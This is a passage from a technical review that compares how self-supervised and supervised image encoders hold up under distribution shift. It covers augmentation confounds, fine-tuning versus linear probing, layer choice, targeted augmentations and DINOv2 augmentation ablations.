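| FMoW, correlation 1 | 26.9% | 25.7% | 19.7% | 20.4% |

MNIST-CIFAR strongly supports the argument. The supervised network learned the digits and almost nothing about the photographs, so even a classifier trained on its features with digits and photographs paired at random could do little better than guess between car and plane. The self-supervised features captured information about the photographs, as did those of the autoencoders (79.9%).

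But this advantage disappears without OOD labels. When the classifier was trained on ID labels, all the approaches scored about 50%, because the digit predicts the label perfectly in training and the classifier relied on it. The self-supervised features contained the useful information, but the classifier needed OOD labels to use it.

The supervised network also seems to fail only when the correlation is perfect. When Shi and colleagues lowered the correlation between colour and shape in CdSprites from 1 to 0.75, a classifier trained on OOD labels identified the shapes perfectly from either supervised or self-supervised features. When colour doesn't predict every label, learning shape helps a supervised network reduce its training error. Perfect correlations may be rare in practice, since collections of cow photographs usually include a few taken on beaches.

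Results on the real datasets are mixed. The self-supervised lead on Camelyon17 is 3 points when the classifier trains on OOD labels and 1.6 when it trains on ID labels. With OOD labels, the individual self-supervised methods range from 86.7% (SimSiam) to 92.7% (SimCLR), so the choice among them matters more than whether pretraining uses labels. In two rows of the table, self-supervised features lead with OOD labels but fall very slightly behind with ID labels. The autoencoders' results depend even more on which labels train the classifier. On Camelyon17, they matched supervised training with OOD labels (86.9%) but fell to 55.2%, close to chance, with ID labels.

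### Is a small drop in accuracy worth having?

Shift sensitivity differs most between methods on FMoW, where it is 37.7 points for supervised training, 9.1 for the self-supervised methods and 5.0 for the autoencoders. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that features learned without labels are more stable.

ID accuracy, the sum of $s$ and OOD accuracy, was 73.3% for supervised training, 38.7% for the self-supervised methods and 27.8% for the autoencoders. The supervised network could therefore lose much more accuracy, and it was still 6 points ahead on OOD data. A low shift sensitivity doesn't by itself show that features are robust, since an encoder that gave every image the same output would have a shift sensitivity of about zero.

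Measuring effective robustness, as Taori and colleagues define it, requires comparing the self-supervised features with supervised networks that also score about 39% on ID images. Shi and colleagues don't make that comparison, so we can't tell from their figures whether the smaller drop reflects robustness or low accuracy on FMoW. A small drop is still somewhat useful, because it makes ID accuracy a better predictor of OOD accuracy. With an unchanged classifier, someone who knew only the ID accuracies would overestimate OOD accuracy by about 45 points for the supervised network and about 16 for the self-supervised ones, though they would still be right to choose the supervised network.

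### The same mistakes

If the two kinds of training led to very different features, we would expect the networks to make different mistakes. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, compared eight self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders with 24 supervised networks, all trained on ImageNet. They measured how far two networks fail on the same images with

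$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two networks with 80% accuracy would agree in this sense on 68% of images by chance, so if they agree on 84%, $\kappa$ is 0.5.

Self-supervised and supervised networks made similar errors on silhouettes, edge drawings and images with conflicting shape and texture. Their errors were as similar as those of two networks of the same kind, and neither kind made errors much like people's. Most self-supervised networks also favoured texture over shape, as supervised ones did, so they tended to classify a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant.

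*Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021) found that the features of SimCLR and supervised networks diverge sharply in the last block of layers, where only SimCLR becomes invariant to the augmentations it was trained with. Even when the two networks make similar errors, their final features may therefore not work equally well for a new classifier.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested 12 kinds of image distortion. The self-supervised networks were generally no more robust than the supervised ones, but SimCLR was much more robust than the other self-supervised networks to uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering, which keeps only fine detail. Their 2020 paper left open whether SimCLR's training objective or its augmentations were responsible.

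### How much is due to augmentation?

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa et al., 2021) compared SimCLR with supervised networks that used the same augmentations. The supervised networks generalised in the same way, so SimCLR's advantage came from its augmentations.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, had already measured how much augmentation can affect a supervised ResNet-50. Each row of the table adds a change to those above it. The last column is for images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. Among the images that the network classified correctly by either shape or texture, it gives the share classified by shape.

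| Augmentation | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | Decisions by shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 76.6% | 22.4% | 19.5% |
| Colour distortion | 76.9% | 28.1% | 25.8% |
| Blur | 76.8% | 29.0% | 30.7% |
| Noise | 75.9% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 73.5% | 30.9% | 48.7% |

Colour distortion alone raised accuracy on sketches by 5.7 points without lowering ImageNet accuracy. Someone comparing SimCLR, which trains with colour distortion, to an ordinary supervised network could easily mistake such a gain for a benefit of training without labels. Hermann and colleagues found that augmentation affected texture bias much more than the training objective or the architecture did.

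Using the same augmentations for both kinds of training removes this confound but may favour one of them, since the strong augmentations that Chen and colleagues found best for SimCLR can work less well for supervised training.

The confound affects several results that favour self-supervision. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) tested published ResNet-50 encoders on five datasets after distorting brightness or shuffling parts of the images. Nine self-supervised encoders lost 33% to 37% of their accuracy on average, and two supervised ones lost 40% and 41%. But these encoders came from different projects, which used different augmentations.

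*Can Self-Supervised Representation Learning Methods Withstand Distribution Shifts and Corruptions?* (Chhipa, Holmgren and colleagues, 2023) reports errors on ImageNet-C of 70.5 to 76.0 for six self-supervised encoders and 76.7 for a supervised one. The supervised encoder was trained with different augmentations, and its error may also be on a different scale. That figure comes from the original benchmark, which divides each error by that of AlexNet, an older network, whereas nearly all the self-supervised figures equal the plain average error rates that Chhipa, Holmgren and colleagues also report.

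### When the training images are corrupted

The ranking can reverse when the pretraining images are corrupted. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* also trained networks on distorted versions of 100 ImageNet classes, using the same augmentations for supervised and self-supervised training. Averaged over eight distortions, MoCo-v2 lost 28% of its accuracy. The supervised network lost 11% based on the individual results, although the paper's text gives 6.65%.

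Part of the reason is that shuffling an image's patches before cropping it leaves the crop without a consistent layout. When CIFAR-10 images were cropped first and then shuffled, MoCo-v2 lost 2% to 11%, about as little as the supervised network. The apparent weakness of contrastive learning was largely due to a mismatch between the augmentation and the data.

Replacing real training images with generated ones gave the opposite result. Accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test images fell from 87.8% to 80.0% with supervised training but only from 82.6% to 82.2% with MoCo-v2, which left MoCo-v2 2.2 points ahead.

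Low-resolution training images are another weakness of self-supervised pretraining. Cole, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, pretrained on degraded ImageNet photographs, then trained and tested a linear classifier on clean ones. Halving the resolution lowered SimCLR's accuracy by about 15 points, and quartering it lowered accuracy by about 34. Both reductions had a much smaller effect on supervised pretraining.

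In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compare SimCLR with supervised training, using the same images, augmentations and architecture for both. They corrupted every image in CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-50 on the result, either with SimCLR or with labels. As fog or frost became heavier, supervised accuracy stayed fairly stable, while SimCLR's could fall from about 80% to 40%. The experiment shows how well each kind of training ignores irrelevant variation, but it doesn't test distribution shift, because the test images had the same corruption as the training images.

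Their theory covers linear encoders. Suppose that images vary along some directions that matter and others that are pure noise. Along each direction, let $V$ be the variance between images and $A$ the variance that augmentation adds. An encoder that matches views keeps the directions with the highest values of

$$\frac{V}{V+A}$$

For example, let an important direction have $V = 1$ and a noise direction $V = 4$, with $A = 0.25$ for both. The value is 0.80 for the important direction and 0.94 for the noise, so an encoder with room for only one direction keeps the noise. More images don't help, because neither value depends on the number of images. With enough images, a supervised linear model learns to ignore the noise, since the noise is unrelated to the labels.

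Adding similar noise during augmentation fixes the problem. In this example, the encoder drops the noise direction once augmentation adds more than 0.75 of variance along it. A linear autoencoder would need more than 15.75, because large variations matter more when the task is to reconstruct the image.

Experiments with deep networks partly support this. Adding light fog as an augmentation raised SimCLR's accuracy on heavily fogged images from 49.0% to 67.1%. Across 16 corruptions at five strengths, adding the matching corruption helped SimCLR in 67.5% of cases. Van Assel and colleagues also trained models on corrupted ImageNet images. Between the mildest and the most severe corruption, MAE lost an average of 25% of its accuracy, compared with 10.5% for DINO.

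*Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) found a similar ranking when the dataset itself changed, from CrisisMMD to DMD, two collections of disaster images. Contrastive methods and DINO generally held up better than MAE. The paper compares self-supervised methods only with one another, so it doesn't show whether supervised training would have done better.

### What the encoder was pretrained on

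Differences in pretraining data can also be mistaken for differences between objectives. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compared networks with and without pretraining. On real-world datasets, a ResNet-50 scored 52.6% from scratch and 67.8% with pretraining, while a ResNet-101 scored 47.0% and 67.5%, so pretraining mattered much more than depth. A comparison in which only the self-supervised network trains on extra images therefore can't show that its gain comes from the objective.

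Albuquerque, Naik and colleagues (2020) reported an early result in favour of self-supervision in *Improving out-of-distribution generalization via multi-task self-supervised pretraining*. They pretrained AlexNet on the same ImageNet images with either self-supervision or labels, then fine-tuned it on several domains. The self-supervised networks did better on unseen domains that differ greatly from ImageNet, such as sketches. However, one of the pretraining tasks, DeepCluster, filters out colour and emphasises edges before the network receives the image, which could itself help with sketches. They also reported the best accuracy reached on the unseen domain at any point in training, and a user without labels from that domain couldn't identify that point.

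Cole and colleagues varied the pretraining domain by training SimCLR on a million images from each of four collections: iNat21 (plants and animals), ImageNet, Places365 (scenes) and GLC20 (remote sensing). The table gives linear probe accuracy, or mean average precision for GLC20. The supervised networks were trained from scratch on all the images in the collection named in their column.

| Pretraining | iNat21 | ImageNet | Places365 | GLC20 |
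|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR on iNat21 | 49.3% | 51.9% | 41.6% | 70.7% |
| SimCLR on ImageNet | 37.3% | 64.4% | 48.6% | 71.6% |
| SimCLR on Places365 | 29.2% | 49.1% | 50.1% | 69.3% |
| SimCLR on GLC20 | 18.7% | 37.2% | 32.9% | 76.9% |
| Supervised | 79.1% | 74.1% | 53.9% | 82.6% |

Pretraining on the test domain was always best, and mixing domains didn't produce more general features. SimCLR reached 60.8% on ImageNet after pretraining on 250,000 ImageNet images, but only 57.4% when Cole and colleagues added 250,000 images from each of the other three collections. They suspect varied images are too easy to tell apart, so the encoder can lower its loss without learning finer features. They tested only collections of about a million images and note that much larger datasets and models may behave differently.

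Whether SimCLR's features or supervised ones transferred better depended on the direction of transfer. SimCLR's features scored 52.0% from iNat21 to ImageNet, compared with 49.0% for supervised features. Supervised features did better from ImageNet to iNat21, scoring 43.4% compared with 38.0% for SimCLR's. One possible reason is that training on species labels does little to help a network learn about furniture or vehicles, whereas ImageNet's labels include many animals.

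The supervised advantage is largest for fine distinctions. On iNat21, SimCLR and supervised training did about equally well at distinguishing kingdoms, such as plants and animals, but supervised training was 30 points better at distinguishing species. Colour jitter may explain part of this gap, but Cole and colleagues doubt that it explains all of it, because a smaller gap of the same kind appears on ImageNet, for which researchers had tuned the augmentations. They suggest that contrastive training groups images by overall similarity. An encoder can usually tell two photographs apart without using details such as beak shape, which may be what distinguishes two species of bird.

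## How much depends on how the features are used afterwards?

Most of the comparisons so far used a frozen encoder and a linear classifier trained on its last layer. People also often fine-tune the whole encoder, read features from an earlier layer, or add augmentations while training on labels. These choices can change the same pretrained encoder's OOD accuracy by more than 10 points.

### How fine-tuning spoils good features

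Fine-tuning usually starts from a pretrained encoder and a classifier, called the head, with random weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain how this combination can damage the features. Their model has two linear layers and predicts a number, $v^\top B x$, where the matrix $B$ is the encoder and the vector $v$ is the head. If the rows of $X$ are the labelled inputs and $Y$ holds their correct answers, the gradient of the squared error for the encoder is

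$$\nabla_B \hat{L} = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

Each row of this gradient is a weighted sum of labelled inputs. If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to all of them, then $Xu = 0$, and the encoder's output for $u$ stays the same however long training lasts. While the head is wrong, the encoder keeps changing along the directions that occur in the labelled data. The head then adapts to the changed features and no longer suits the unchanged ones.

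For example, suppose the correct answer is $20x_1 + 20x_2$, the pretrained encoder outputs $3x_1 + 3x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero in every labelled example. Linear probing sets the head to 20/3, which gives the correct answer for all inputs. Fine-tuning in very small steps from a head of zero ends with a head of 4 and an encoder that outputs $5x_1 + 3x_2$. The model then predicts $20x_1 + 12x_2$, which is correct on the labelled data but 40% too low for any input where only $x_2$ is nonzero.

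Kumar and colleagues prove that, at every moment during fine-tuning,

$$\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min\left(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|\right)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \varepsilon\right)$$

Here $\varphi$ measures how far the initial head is from the right one, $\varepsilon$ is the error of the pretrained features, $k$ is the number of features, and $w_\star$ is the vector of correct weights. $\theta$ is the angle between the directions the encoder uses and those missing from the labelled data, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest variation in the OOD data along any direction. Because the bound subtracts $\varepsilon$, it is informative only when the pretrained features are nearly right. In that case linear probing has a much lower OOD error than fine-tuning. When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better in-distribution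 because it can correct them on that data.

A bad initial head makes $\varphi$ large, so the remedy is to train the head first. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) keeps the encoder frozen until the head is good, then updates both. In the example above, fine-tuning would start with the head at 20/3 and the error at zero, so it would change nothing. The proof that LP-FT avoids the damage covers only perfect features, for which a linear probe alone would be enough.

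Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on ten distribution shifts and chose all settings by ID accuracy. The table shows the averages and the OOD accuracy on three of the ten. CIFAR-10.1 is a new test set collected in nearly the same way as CIFAR-10.

| Method | ID average | OOD average | CIFAR-10.1 | Living-17 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 92.3% | 77.8% | 55.5% |
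| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% | 82.7% | 82.2% | 79.7% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% | 93.5% | 82.6% | 80.7% |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, whose images closely resemble the training images, so they contain few unfamiliar images that a fine-tuned model could get wrong.

The average difference of 7 points comes mostly from three shifts, where linear probing led by 24 points on DomainNet and 18 each on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. On the other five shifts where it won, it led by 2 to 6 points. Fine-tuning was also 5 points worse in-distribution on DomainNet, so the shift can't fully explain the gap there. The encoder for the ImageNet shifts was CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions.

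The evidence for the mechanism itself is mixed. As the theorem would suggest, stopping fine-tuning at the best moment for OOD accuracy raised its average only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing tuned in the same way. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The ID features moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small, whereas in the linear model the unseen directions don't move at all. LP-FT moved both sets of features nearly 20 times less than fine-tuning did.

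Protecting the features also makes sense only if they are good. With an older MoCo encoder that was 10 points less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning reached 71% on the shifted Living-17 images and linear probing reached 66%. Qu and Xie tested LP-FT on measurements of the changing brightness of astronomical objects. Training the head first raised OOD accuracy from 78.6% to 79.5% for a pretrained network, but lowered it from 68.4% to 67.1% for a randomly initialised one.

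### Which layer to read from

According to the tunnel effect hypothesis, proposed in 2023, the early layers of an oversized network make the classes separable, while the later ones (the tunnel) only compress the features and make them less useful for other data. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how general this is in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* They trained 64 networks with labels, fitted a linear classifier to each layer, and calculated how much of the best layer's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy remained at the last layer before the output. "OOD" here mostly means new tasks with their own labels, such as flowers, birds and aircraft.

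Of the 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80% of the best accuracy. The table shows how the average share changed in paired comparisons.

| Change to the network or its training | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random crops and flips | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Increase depth from 11 to 17 layers | 89.2% | 69.4% |
| Enlarge the first filter from 3×3 to 7×7 | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Shrink the feature maps in the first layers | 84.4% | 64.9% |
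| Raise parameters per training image from 75 to 168 | 87.2% | 62.8% |

Some of these pairs differ in more than one respect. For instance, the comparisons of filter size and parameter count are both between a plain convolutional network and a ResNet. When Harun and colleagues analysed all the variables together, the number of training classes had the largest effect on this measure and augmentation the second largest. Whether the network was convolutional or a transformer mattered least. More classes helped greatly even with the number of images fixed at 10,000, while more images per class had relatively little effect. Higher resolution helped too. Variety in the training data therefore seems to keep the last layers useful, and augmentation is an easy way to add it.

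The controlled experiments cover only supervised networks. Harun and colleagues also examined eight published ImageNet encoders, five of them self-supervised, and found no tunnel in six. The other two, one supervised and one self-supervised ResNet-50, had weak tunnels. The strong tunnels occurred mainly in networks trained on small or low-resolution datasets.

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested much larger encoders. They compared 15 vision transformers on 18 datasets, reading features at different depths and at eight points inside every block. One of these points is the hidden activation, an intermediate result in the block's feed-forward network. The table gives average accuracy for the 307-million-parameter version of each encoder. AIMv2 is an autoregressive encoder, trained to predict a sequence step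 by step.

| Encoder | Output of last block | Hidden activation of last block | Best point for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised transformer | 66.0% | 68.3% | 70.4% |
| DINOv2 | 78.0% | 79.3% | 80.4% |
| AIMv2 | 79.4% | 80.1% | 81.2% |
| DINOv3 | 79.8% | 80.2% | 81.5% |

The last column overstates what a user could gain, because it reports the best of many points, chosen by test accuracy. The hidden activation is generally a longer vector than the block's output, so part of its advantage may come from the larger classifier it allows.

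For DINOv3, the output of the last block is close to optimal on ordinary photographs. Taking features from another point in the network didn't improve accuracy on flowers or pets, and improved it by at most 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10. The gains were larger on images less like typical photographs, reaching 7.0 percentage points on Quickdraw, a collection of quick sketches, and 5.8 on iWildCam. Across all the encoders, the best point was in the last block more often than in any other, so large encoders don't generally have a tunnel.

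Under distribution shift, however, earlier layers become more useful. Odonnat and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted versions of its test images. As the corruption got heavier, the best point in the network to take features from moved to earlier layers, and choosing it helped more. A user would need labelled examples of the corruption to find that point, since clean images would favour a later layer.

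The choice of layer matters less after fine-tuning. Before Odonnat and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder on data very different from its pretraining images, its accuracy on the new data peaked in the middle layers. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers. Choosing the best point in the network also helped less for the encoders with more pretraining. It removed 15.7% of the error for the supervised transformers but 7.6% for DINOv3, although the two families differ in many other ways.

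### Failures that pretraining can and cannot fix

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) separates two reasons why a fine-tuned network fails. The network may have to extrapolate to images unlike any labelled ones, such as night scenes after training on daytime photographs, or the labelled data may be biased. For example, if 90% of the labelled cats are indoors and 90% of the labelled dogs are outdoors, the network may misclassify an outdoor cat even though it trained on some outdoor cats.

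They analyse logistic regression on labelled inputs that vary only within a subspace $W$. Provided the loss has a minimum, gradient descent from initial weights $w_{\mathrm{init}}$ ends at

$$\hat{w} = w^*_{W} + P_{W^\perp}\, w_{\mathrm{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the labelled data. The second is the part of the initial weights orthogonal to $W$, which training never changes. Pretraining affects only $w_{\mathrm{init}}$, so it can influence predictions only along directions missing from the labelled data. In the two-layer model of Kumar and colleagues, the unchanged directions were a problem because the head changed while they stayed fixed. This model has no separate head, so whatever pretraining contributed remains intact.

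A perfect correlation counts as extrapolation in this theory. If every labelled cow stands on grass, the labelled data never vary along the direction that separates cows from grass, so pretraining can still determine the model's behaviour along that direction. If the labelled data include enough varied counterexamples, they determine the final weights regardless of the initial weights.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran two experiments in which they tinted images by mixing every pixel with 25% of some colour. To test extrapolation, they trained on normal ImageNet photographs and tested on randomly tinted ones. To test bias, they gave half of the training images a colour specific to their class and the other half a random colour, then tested on images with random colours only. They fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers, one of them CLIP, and compared them with the same architecture trained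 from scratch. Pretraining brought substantial effective robustness in the first experiment and almost none in the second. The second result held for most strengths of the correlation between colour and class, but it weakened when 90% of the training images had their class's colour, perhaps because the pretrained networks learned more from the few exceptions.

This rule applies to networks whose weights are all trained on the biased labels, but a frozen encoder can behave differently. If the augmentations used to train the encoder have removed tint from its features, a linear classifier can't learn to rely on tint, however well tint predicts the label. If the features still contain the misleading cue, the classifier may use it. Shi and colleagues measured this linear head bias.

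More pretraining data or a larger encoder therefore doesn't replace unbiased labelled data, but a good encoder can reduce how much of it a user needs. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. Fine-tuning CLIP on the whole dataset to recognise blond hair brought very little effective robustness, measured on whichever combination of sex and hair colour had the lowest accuracy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then built a set of only 64 images, in which each photograph had an edited copy with the other hair colour. Fine-tuning on this set gave both high accuracy and high effective robustness, even though all 64 images showed women and the network had to extrapolate to men. Networks trained from scratch needed many more examples to reach comparable accuracy.

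### Augmentations chosen for a known shift

Editing hair colour breaks one correlation in a few images. An augmentation can do something similar for every labelled image, if the user knows what will change in the new domain. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, point out that some properties that differ between domains are still worth keeping. The background of a camera-trap photograph, for example, contains details peculiar to one camera, such as the number of trees, but it also shows the habitat. Habitat helps identify animals even at new cameras, since African elephants, for instance, don't live in Guatemalan forests.

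A targeted augmentation randomises the misleading properties and keeps the useful ones. Generic augmentations, such as flips, usually leave both unchanged, and domain-invariant augmentations randomise both. Gao and colleagues compare the three kinds in a linear model with $D$ training domains and unlimited images from each. Here $p$ is the number of properties that differ between domains, and $C$ is the extra OOD error of a model that ignores all of these properties. The last column gives the bounds for 200 domains, 5 useful properties and 500 misleading ones, with 10 times as much variance between domains as within them.

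| Augmentation | Expected extra OOD error | With 200 domains |
|---|---|---|
| None or generic | At least $C(1 - D/p)$ | At least 60% of $C$ |
| Domain-invariant | Exactly $C$ | 100% of $C$ |
| Targeted | Of order $C\,\log D / D$ | At most 6% of $C$ |

When there are fewer domains than properties, some misleading property will match the labels by chance, and more images from the same domains can't show that the match is accidental. Removing the misleading properties leaves only five properties to learn about, and 200 domains are plenty for that.

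Their experiments on iWildCam partly follow the theory. Without augmentation, macro F1 on new cameras was 30.2. Pasting each animal onto backgrounds from any training camera raised it to 34.7, and using only backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the same species, which roughly preserves the habitat, raised it to 36.5. The gain from arbitrary backgrounds contradicts the infinite-data theory, in which discarding the habitat is the worst option, but agrees with Gao and colleagues' simulations with few images. On Camelyon17, randomly varying the colours of the two tissue stains gave 90.5% accuracy at the new hospital, compared with 75.3% for the best alternative they tested.

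Qu and Xie's method, Connect Later, pretrains on unlabelled data with generic augmentations, then fine-tunes on labelled source data with targeted ones. Pretraining should produce features that separate the classes within each domain and can serve several tasks, and generic augmentations are often enough for that. Targeted augmentations may not be possible at this stage because some depend on labels. For example, limiting an animal's backgrounds to those where its species is found requires knowing the species.

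Augmentations can also remove information that another task requires. Qu and Xie used one pretrained network both to classify astronomical objects and to estimate their redshift, which indicates how far away they are. Labels exist mainly for nearby objects, so the targeted augmentation simulates how each object would look from further away. A contrastive encoder trained to match such views would tend to lose the redshift, which the second task has to predict. During fine-tuning the task is known, so researchers can choose an augmentation that suits it.

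Stronger generic augmentations do not replace targeted ones. Qu and Xie pretrained the astronomical network by masking, and hiding 90% of the observations gave worse OOD accuracy than hiding 60%. They suspect that very strong augmentations connect different classes as well as different domains. Targeted augmentation cannot replace pretraining either, because it may not directly reach some target data, as in the eight-image example of Shen and colleagues. Qu and Xie construct a similar example in which only pretraining combined with targeted augmentation achieves zero target error.

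The table gives their results on the target domains, measured by macro F1 for iWildCam, accuracy for the next two columns, and root mean squared error for redshift, where lower is better.

| Training | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | Astronomical objects | Redshift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 30.4 | 65.2% | 61.3% | 0.320 |
| Pretraining, ordinary fine-tuning | 31.2 | 91.4% | 67.8% | 0.277 |
| Labels with targeted augmentation | 36.1 | 90.5% | 67.5% | 0.286 |
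| Connect Later | 36.9 | 94.9% | 79.9% | 0.247 |

For astronomical objects, pretraining and targeted augmentation each add about 6 points alone, but together they add almost 19, more than the sum. On Camelyon17, either one alone gives most of the improvement, while on iWildCam nearly all of it comes from the targeted augmentation. The iWildCam encoder was pretrained on ImageNet, whereas the Camelyon17 encoder was pretrained on unlabelled tissue slides. This difference may explain better than the connectivity estimates do why pretraining adds little on iWildCam.

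Targeted augmentation helps less when the encoder is stronger. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model, varying the stain colours raised accuracy on Camelyon17 only from 96.0% to 97.1%, and pasting animals onto new backgrounds raised macro F1 on iWildCam from 43.5 to 45.5. Qu and Xie found a similar gain, from 42.8 to 44.2, on iWildCam with the same CLIP architecture.

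## Do large self-supervised models still need hand-designed augmentations?

With enough images, pretraining may depend less on hand-designed augmentation. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) cites older experiments with 1.3 million training images, in which SimCLR lost 27.6 points of ImageNet accuracy, and BYOL 13.1, when random cropping and resizing were the only augmentations. Moutakanni and colleagues repeated the test with DINOv2 on up to 142 million images.

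### Four ways to train DINOv2

DINOv2 trains a student network with two objectives. The DINO objective trains it to match a teacher network's output across crops of an image, while the iBOT objective hides some patches from the student and trains it to predict the teacher's features for them. Each image is cropped into two large views and eight small ones. The usual recipe then applies random colour changes, blur and flips to each crop separately. Moutakanni and colleagues compared this recipe with three simpler ones, all of which kept the masking.

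| Setting | Cropping | Colour changes, blur and flips |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Random position, size and proportions | Different for every crop |
| Shared | Random position, size and proportions | The same for all crops of an image |
| Crop + Resize | Random position, size and proportions | None |
| Crop | Random position, fixed zoom | None |

The Shared setting separates two effects of augmentation: it makes the training images more varied, and it trains the network to ignore the alterations when crops of the same image are altered differently. In the Shared setting, all crops of a dog photograph might be greenish in one pass through the data and grey in the next. The network trains on both versions, but the loss never requires it to give a green crop and a grey one the same output. The difference between Original and Shared therefore measures the effect of requiring invariance, and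 the difference between Shared and Crop + Resize measures the effect of the extra variety.

With a transformer of about 300 million parameters trained on ImageNet, the Original setting scored 1.3 points higher than Shared in linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. The gap was 1.0 points after training on ImageNet-22k (about 14 million images) and 0.4 after training on LVD-142M (142 million). When the network trained only on ImageNet, removing the alterations altogether lowered accuracy much more than sharing them did, and longer training then made the results worse, probably through overfitting. On the larger collections, longer training helped all four settings, and they ended within about a point of one another.

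Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentation mainly acts as extra data and that invariance is secondary. Their results without masking only partly support this. The table gives linear-probe accuracy after pretraining on LVD-142M. The iNaturalist figures are for iNaturalist 2018.

| Setting | ImageNet, with masking | ImageNet, without | iNaturalist, with masking | iNaturalist, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
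| Original | 84.4% | 84.0% | 73.6% | 74.7% |
| Shared | 84.0% | 82.6% | 73.6% | 74.1% |
| Crop + Resize | 83.5% | 82.6% | 71.1% | 71.3% |
| Crop | 83.4% | 82.1% | 71.4% | 69.8% |

Without masking, removing the invariance requirement lowered the ImageNet score by 1.4 points, and also removing the extra variety lowered it no further. On iNaturalist the variety mattered more, accounting for a 2.8-point drop compared with 0.6 for invariance. So the claim that invariance hardly matters at scale holds for DINOv2 with masking, but not for every task without it.

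The Shared setting doesn't remove invariance completely either. Moutakanni and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between the features of 16 altered views of an image. It was 0.69 for Original, 0.64 for Shared, 0.58 for Crop + Resize and 0.56 for Crop. Training on altered images makes a network somewhat invariant to the alterations, even if no positive pair requires it.

The measured benefit of augmentation also depends on tuning. On ImageNet, Crop + Resize reached 49.6% with training settings designed for long runs on large collections, but 78.7% with settings designed for short runs on ImageNet. Changing just the learning rate raised the first figure to 74.2%. Some of the older evidence that these methods collapse without augmentation may therefore reflect settings not tuned for the simpler views. Leaving out the other augmentations lowered performance by 0.6 points for the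 two smallest transformers and 1.5 for the largest, so larger networks probably need more images before they can do without them.

### What cropping alone achieves

An encoder pretrained on ImageNet-22k with the Crop setting reached 84.0% on ImageNet and 74.8% on ImageNet-V2. Moutakanni and colleagues report 78.0% and 66.5% for MAE and 79.3% and 66.0% for I-JEPA, though both were trained on the smaller ImageNet. The Crop encoder's higher score on ImageNet-V2 mostly follows from its higher score on ImageNet.

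Their tests on satellite and medical images are more informative about unfamiliar domains, since the pretraining data included none of them. The first two rows give accuracy. The other rows, which are chest X-ray collections, give the probability (times 100) that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Dataset | Original | Shared | Crop + Resize | Crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
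| FireRisk (satellite) | 59.0 | 60.8 | 60.7 | 60.9 |
| RESISC (satellite) | 91.9 | 91.6 | 91.1 | 92.3 |
| MIMIC | 75.3 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 75.5 |
| CheXpert | 83.3 | 85.6 | 84.1 | 83.0 |
| VinDr | 80.0 | 81.0 | 80.8 | 82.5 |
| NIH-14 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 73.7 | 74.2 |

Each of the three simpler settings beat Original on five of the six datasets, by at most 2.5 points. This is decent evidence that augmentations tuned on everyday photographs don't suit X-rays especially well. But each score comes from a new classifier trained on that dataset's own labels, so the results don't show whether a classifier trained at one hospital would work at another, where an encoder that keeps more colour and texture could do worse.

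On two further tasks, the choice of cropping mattered more than all the colour changes. For traffic signs, Crop reached 85.1%, Original 80.3% and Crop + Resize 76.3%. For logos, Crop + Resize did better than Crop, at 80.8% against 76.9%. Random resizing also trains the model to be invariant to scale, and as with colour, whether that invariance helps depends on the task.

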